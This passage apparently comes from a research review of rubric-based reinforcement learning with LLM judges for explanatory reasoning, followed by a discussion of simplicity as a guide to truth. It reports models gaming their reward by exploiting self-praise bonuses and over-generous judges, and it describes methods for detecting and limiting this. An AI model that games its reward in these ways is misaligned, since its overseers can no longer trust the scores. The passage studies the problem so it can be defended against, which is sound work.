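The model found the bonus as early as step 68 and as late as step 478, taking longest for the features that were least common in good answers early in training. A model would probably learn early to exploit an abductive judge that gives too much credit for detail, because good explanations often mention many details.

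Using a second judge doesn't always reveal the damage. Another model trained with the self-praise bonus fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following test. But on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers, it scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model's 10.3. Wang and colleagues suspect that the learned habits happened to score well with that judge too.

Judges also make errors that nobody planted. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures the share of criteria newly learned by a model, according to the judge used in training, that three stronger judges all reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

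Both judges made similar kinds of errors. In about 36% of cases, the answer met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer left unstated. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related claim or a general mention of the topic.

The judge in CEDAR-GRPO is also gpt-oss-120b. Its coverage score depends on whether the reasoning explicitly connects each detail to the hypothesis, so the score would be too high if the judge filled in unstated connections. Salimi and colleagues considered this kind of risk when they chose their reward terms, and rejected rewards for hedging and self-correction because a model could easily fake both.

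A more accurate judge can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. Even with the stronger judge, the rubric study found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less factually correct and less concise. Coverage is a form of completeness, so a model rewarded for it could likewise use false claims to tie every detail to its hypothesis. In CEDAR-GRPO, the correctness term counters this, and accuracy rose on tasks outside the training data. A designer who removed the reference to accept the iron explanation would also lose that protection and would need another check on the facts.

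To limit the damage, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the rubric keeps changing. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family also grades the same answers. If the training judge were only too generous by a fixed amount, the two scores would rise and fall together. A fall in the stronger judge's score while the training judge's score rises is therefore a sign of exploitation. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training.

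*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also describes a test that needs no second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap normally shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four training runs, the gap tracked the stronger judges' scores, with correlations of at least 0.91. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, around when real improvement stopped, while the training reward was still rising.

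### Does simplicity track truth, or only taste?

If one explanation contains another, the smaller one is at least as probable. "It rained and the sprinkler ran" can't be more probable than "it rained". Most rival explanations don't contain each other, though, and then the one with more assumptions can be more probable. Suppose that in a desert town the chance of rain last night was 1%. The chance that the hose lay on the lawn was 30%, and if it did, the chance that someone had left the tap on was 20%. The hose explanation needs both assumptions, but its probability is 6%, six times that of rain.

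Sun and Saparov justify their quality measure with what they call a mild assumption, that a theory with fewer assumptions is always more probable. The desert lawn is a counterexample. Their introduction also has an example in which the number of assumptions doesn't seem to decide which explanation is better. If we hear birdsong, a bird outside is a better explanation than someone playing a recording. Both could count as a single assumption, and the bird is better mainly because birds are more common outside than people playing recordings of them.

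They also compared their measure with human choices. Three annotators each picked the best of three hypotheses for 100 questions, and the measure's choice matched the majority's 79% of the time. Picking by length matched only 51% of the time, so the measure captures more than brevity. But the instructions told annotators to prefer the most concise hypothesis, so the result shows that the measure matches what people mean by a concise explanation, but not whether they would have valued concision without being asked.

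There is a better argument for simplicity when a hypothesis is a general rule and there are many observations. Imagine writing each rule as a string of $L$ binary digits, so that there are at most $2^L$ rules of that length. Suppose a wrong rule has a one-in-two chance of getting each of $k$ independent yes-or-no observations right. The expected number of wrong rules that fit all the observations by luck is then at most

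$$2^L \times 2^{-k} = 2^{L-k}$$

With 20 observations, this is about 0.001 for rules of 10 digits and about 1,000 for rules of 30 digits. A short rule that fits all 20 is therefore unlikely to be a fluke, while a long one could easily be. If the true rule is long, probably no short rule will fit, so this reasoning doesn't assume that the world is simple.

The results from Batzoglou's puzzles about exceptions fit this argument. Formulas longer than the planted one usually failed on new worlds, while the others usually stayed valid. However, the planted formulas came from a library of fairly simple templates, so the puzzles were bound to favour short answers somewhat. Among formulas that stayed valid on the new worlds, those no longer than the planted one also gained more unnecessary exceptions, at 0.95 per world compared with 0.52 for the longer ones. The shorter formulas tended to be too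 broad, and a reward for brevity alone would encourage that.

Simplicity was a weaker guide in IBE-Eval's everyday questions. Choosing by proof depth or new concepts gave the right option at most 67% of the time, and "right" meant the option the dataset's makers considered more plausible. A single event such as Brad's whistling provides too few observations for the argument about flukes to help. A judge comparing the penny with the shooting star would learn more from how often people throw coins into fountains than from counting the assumptions in each story.
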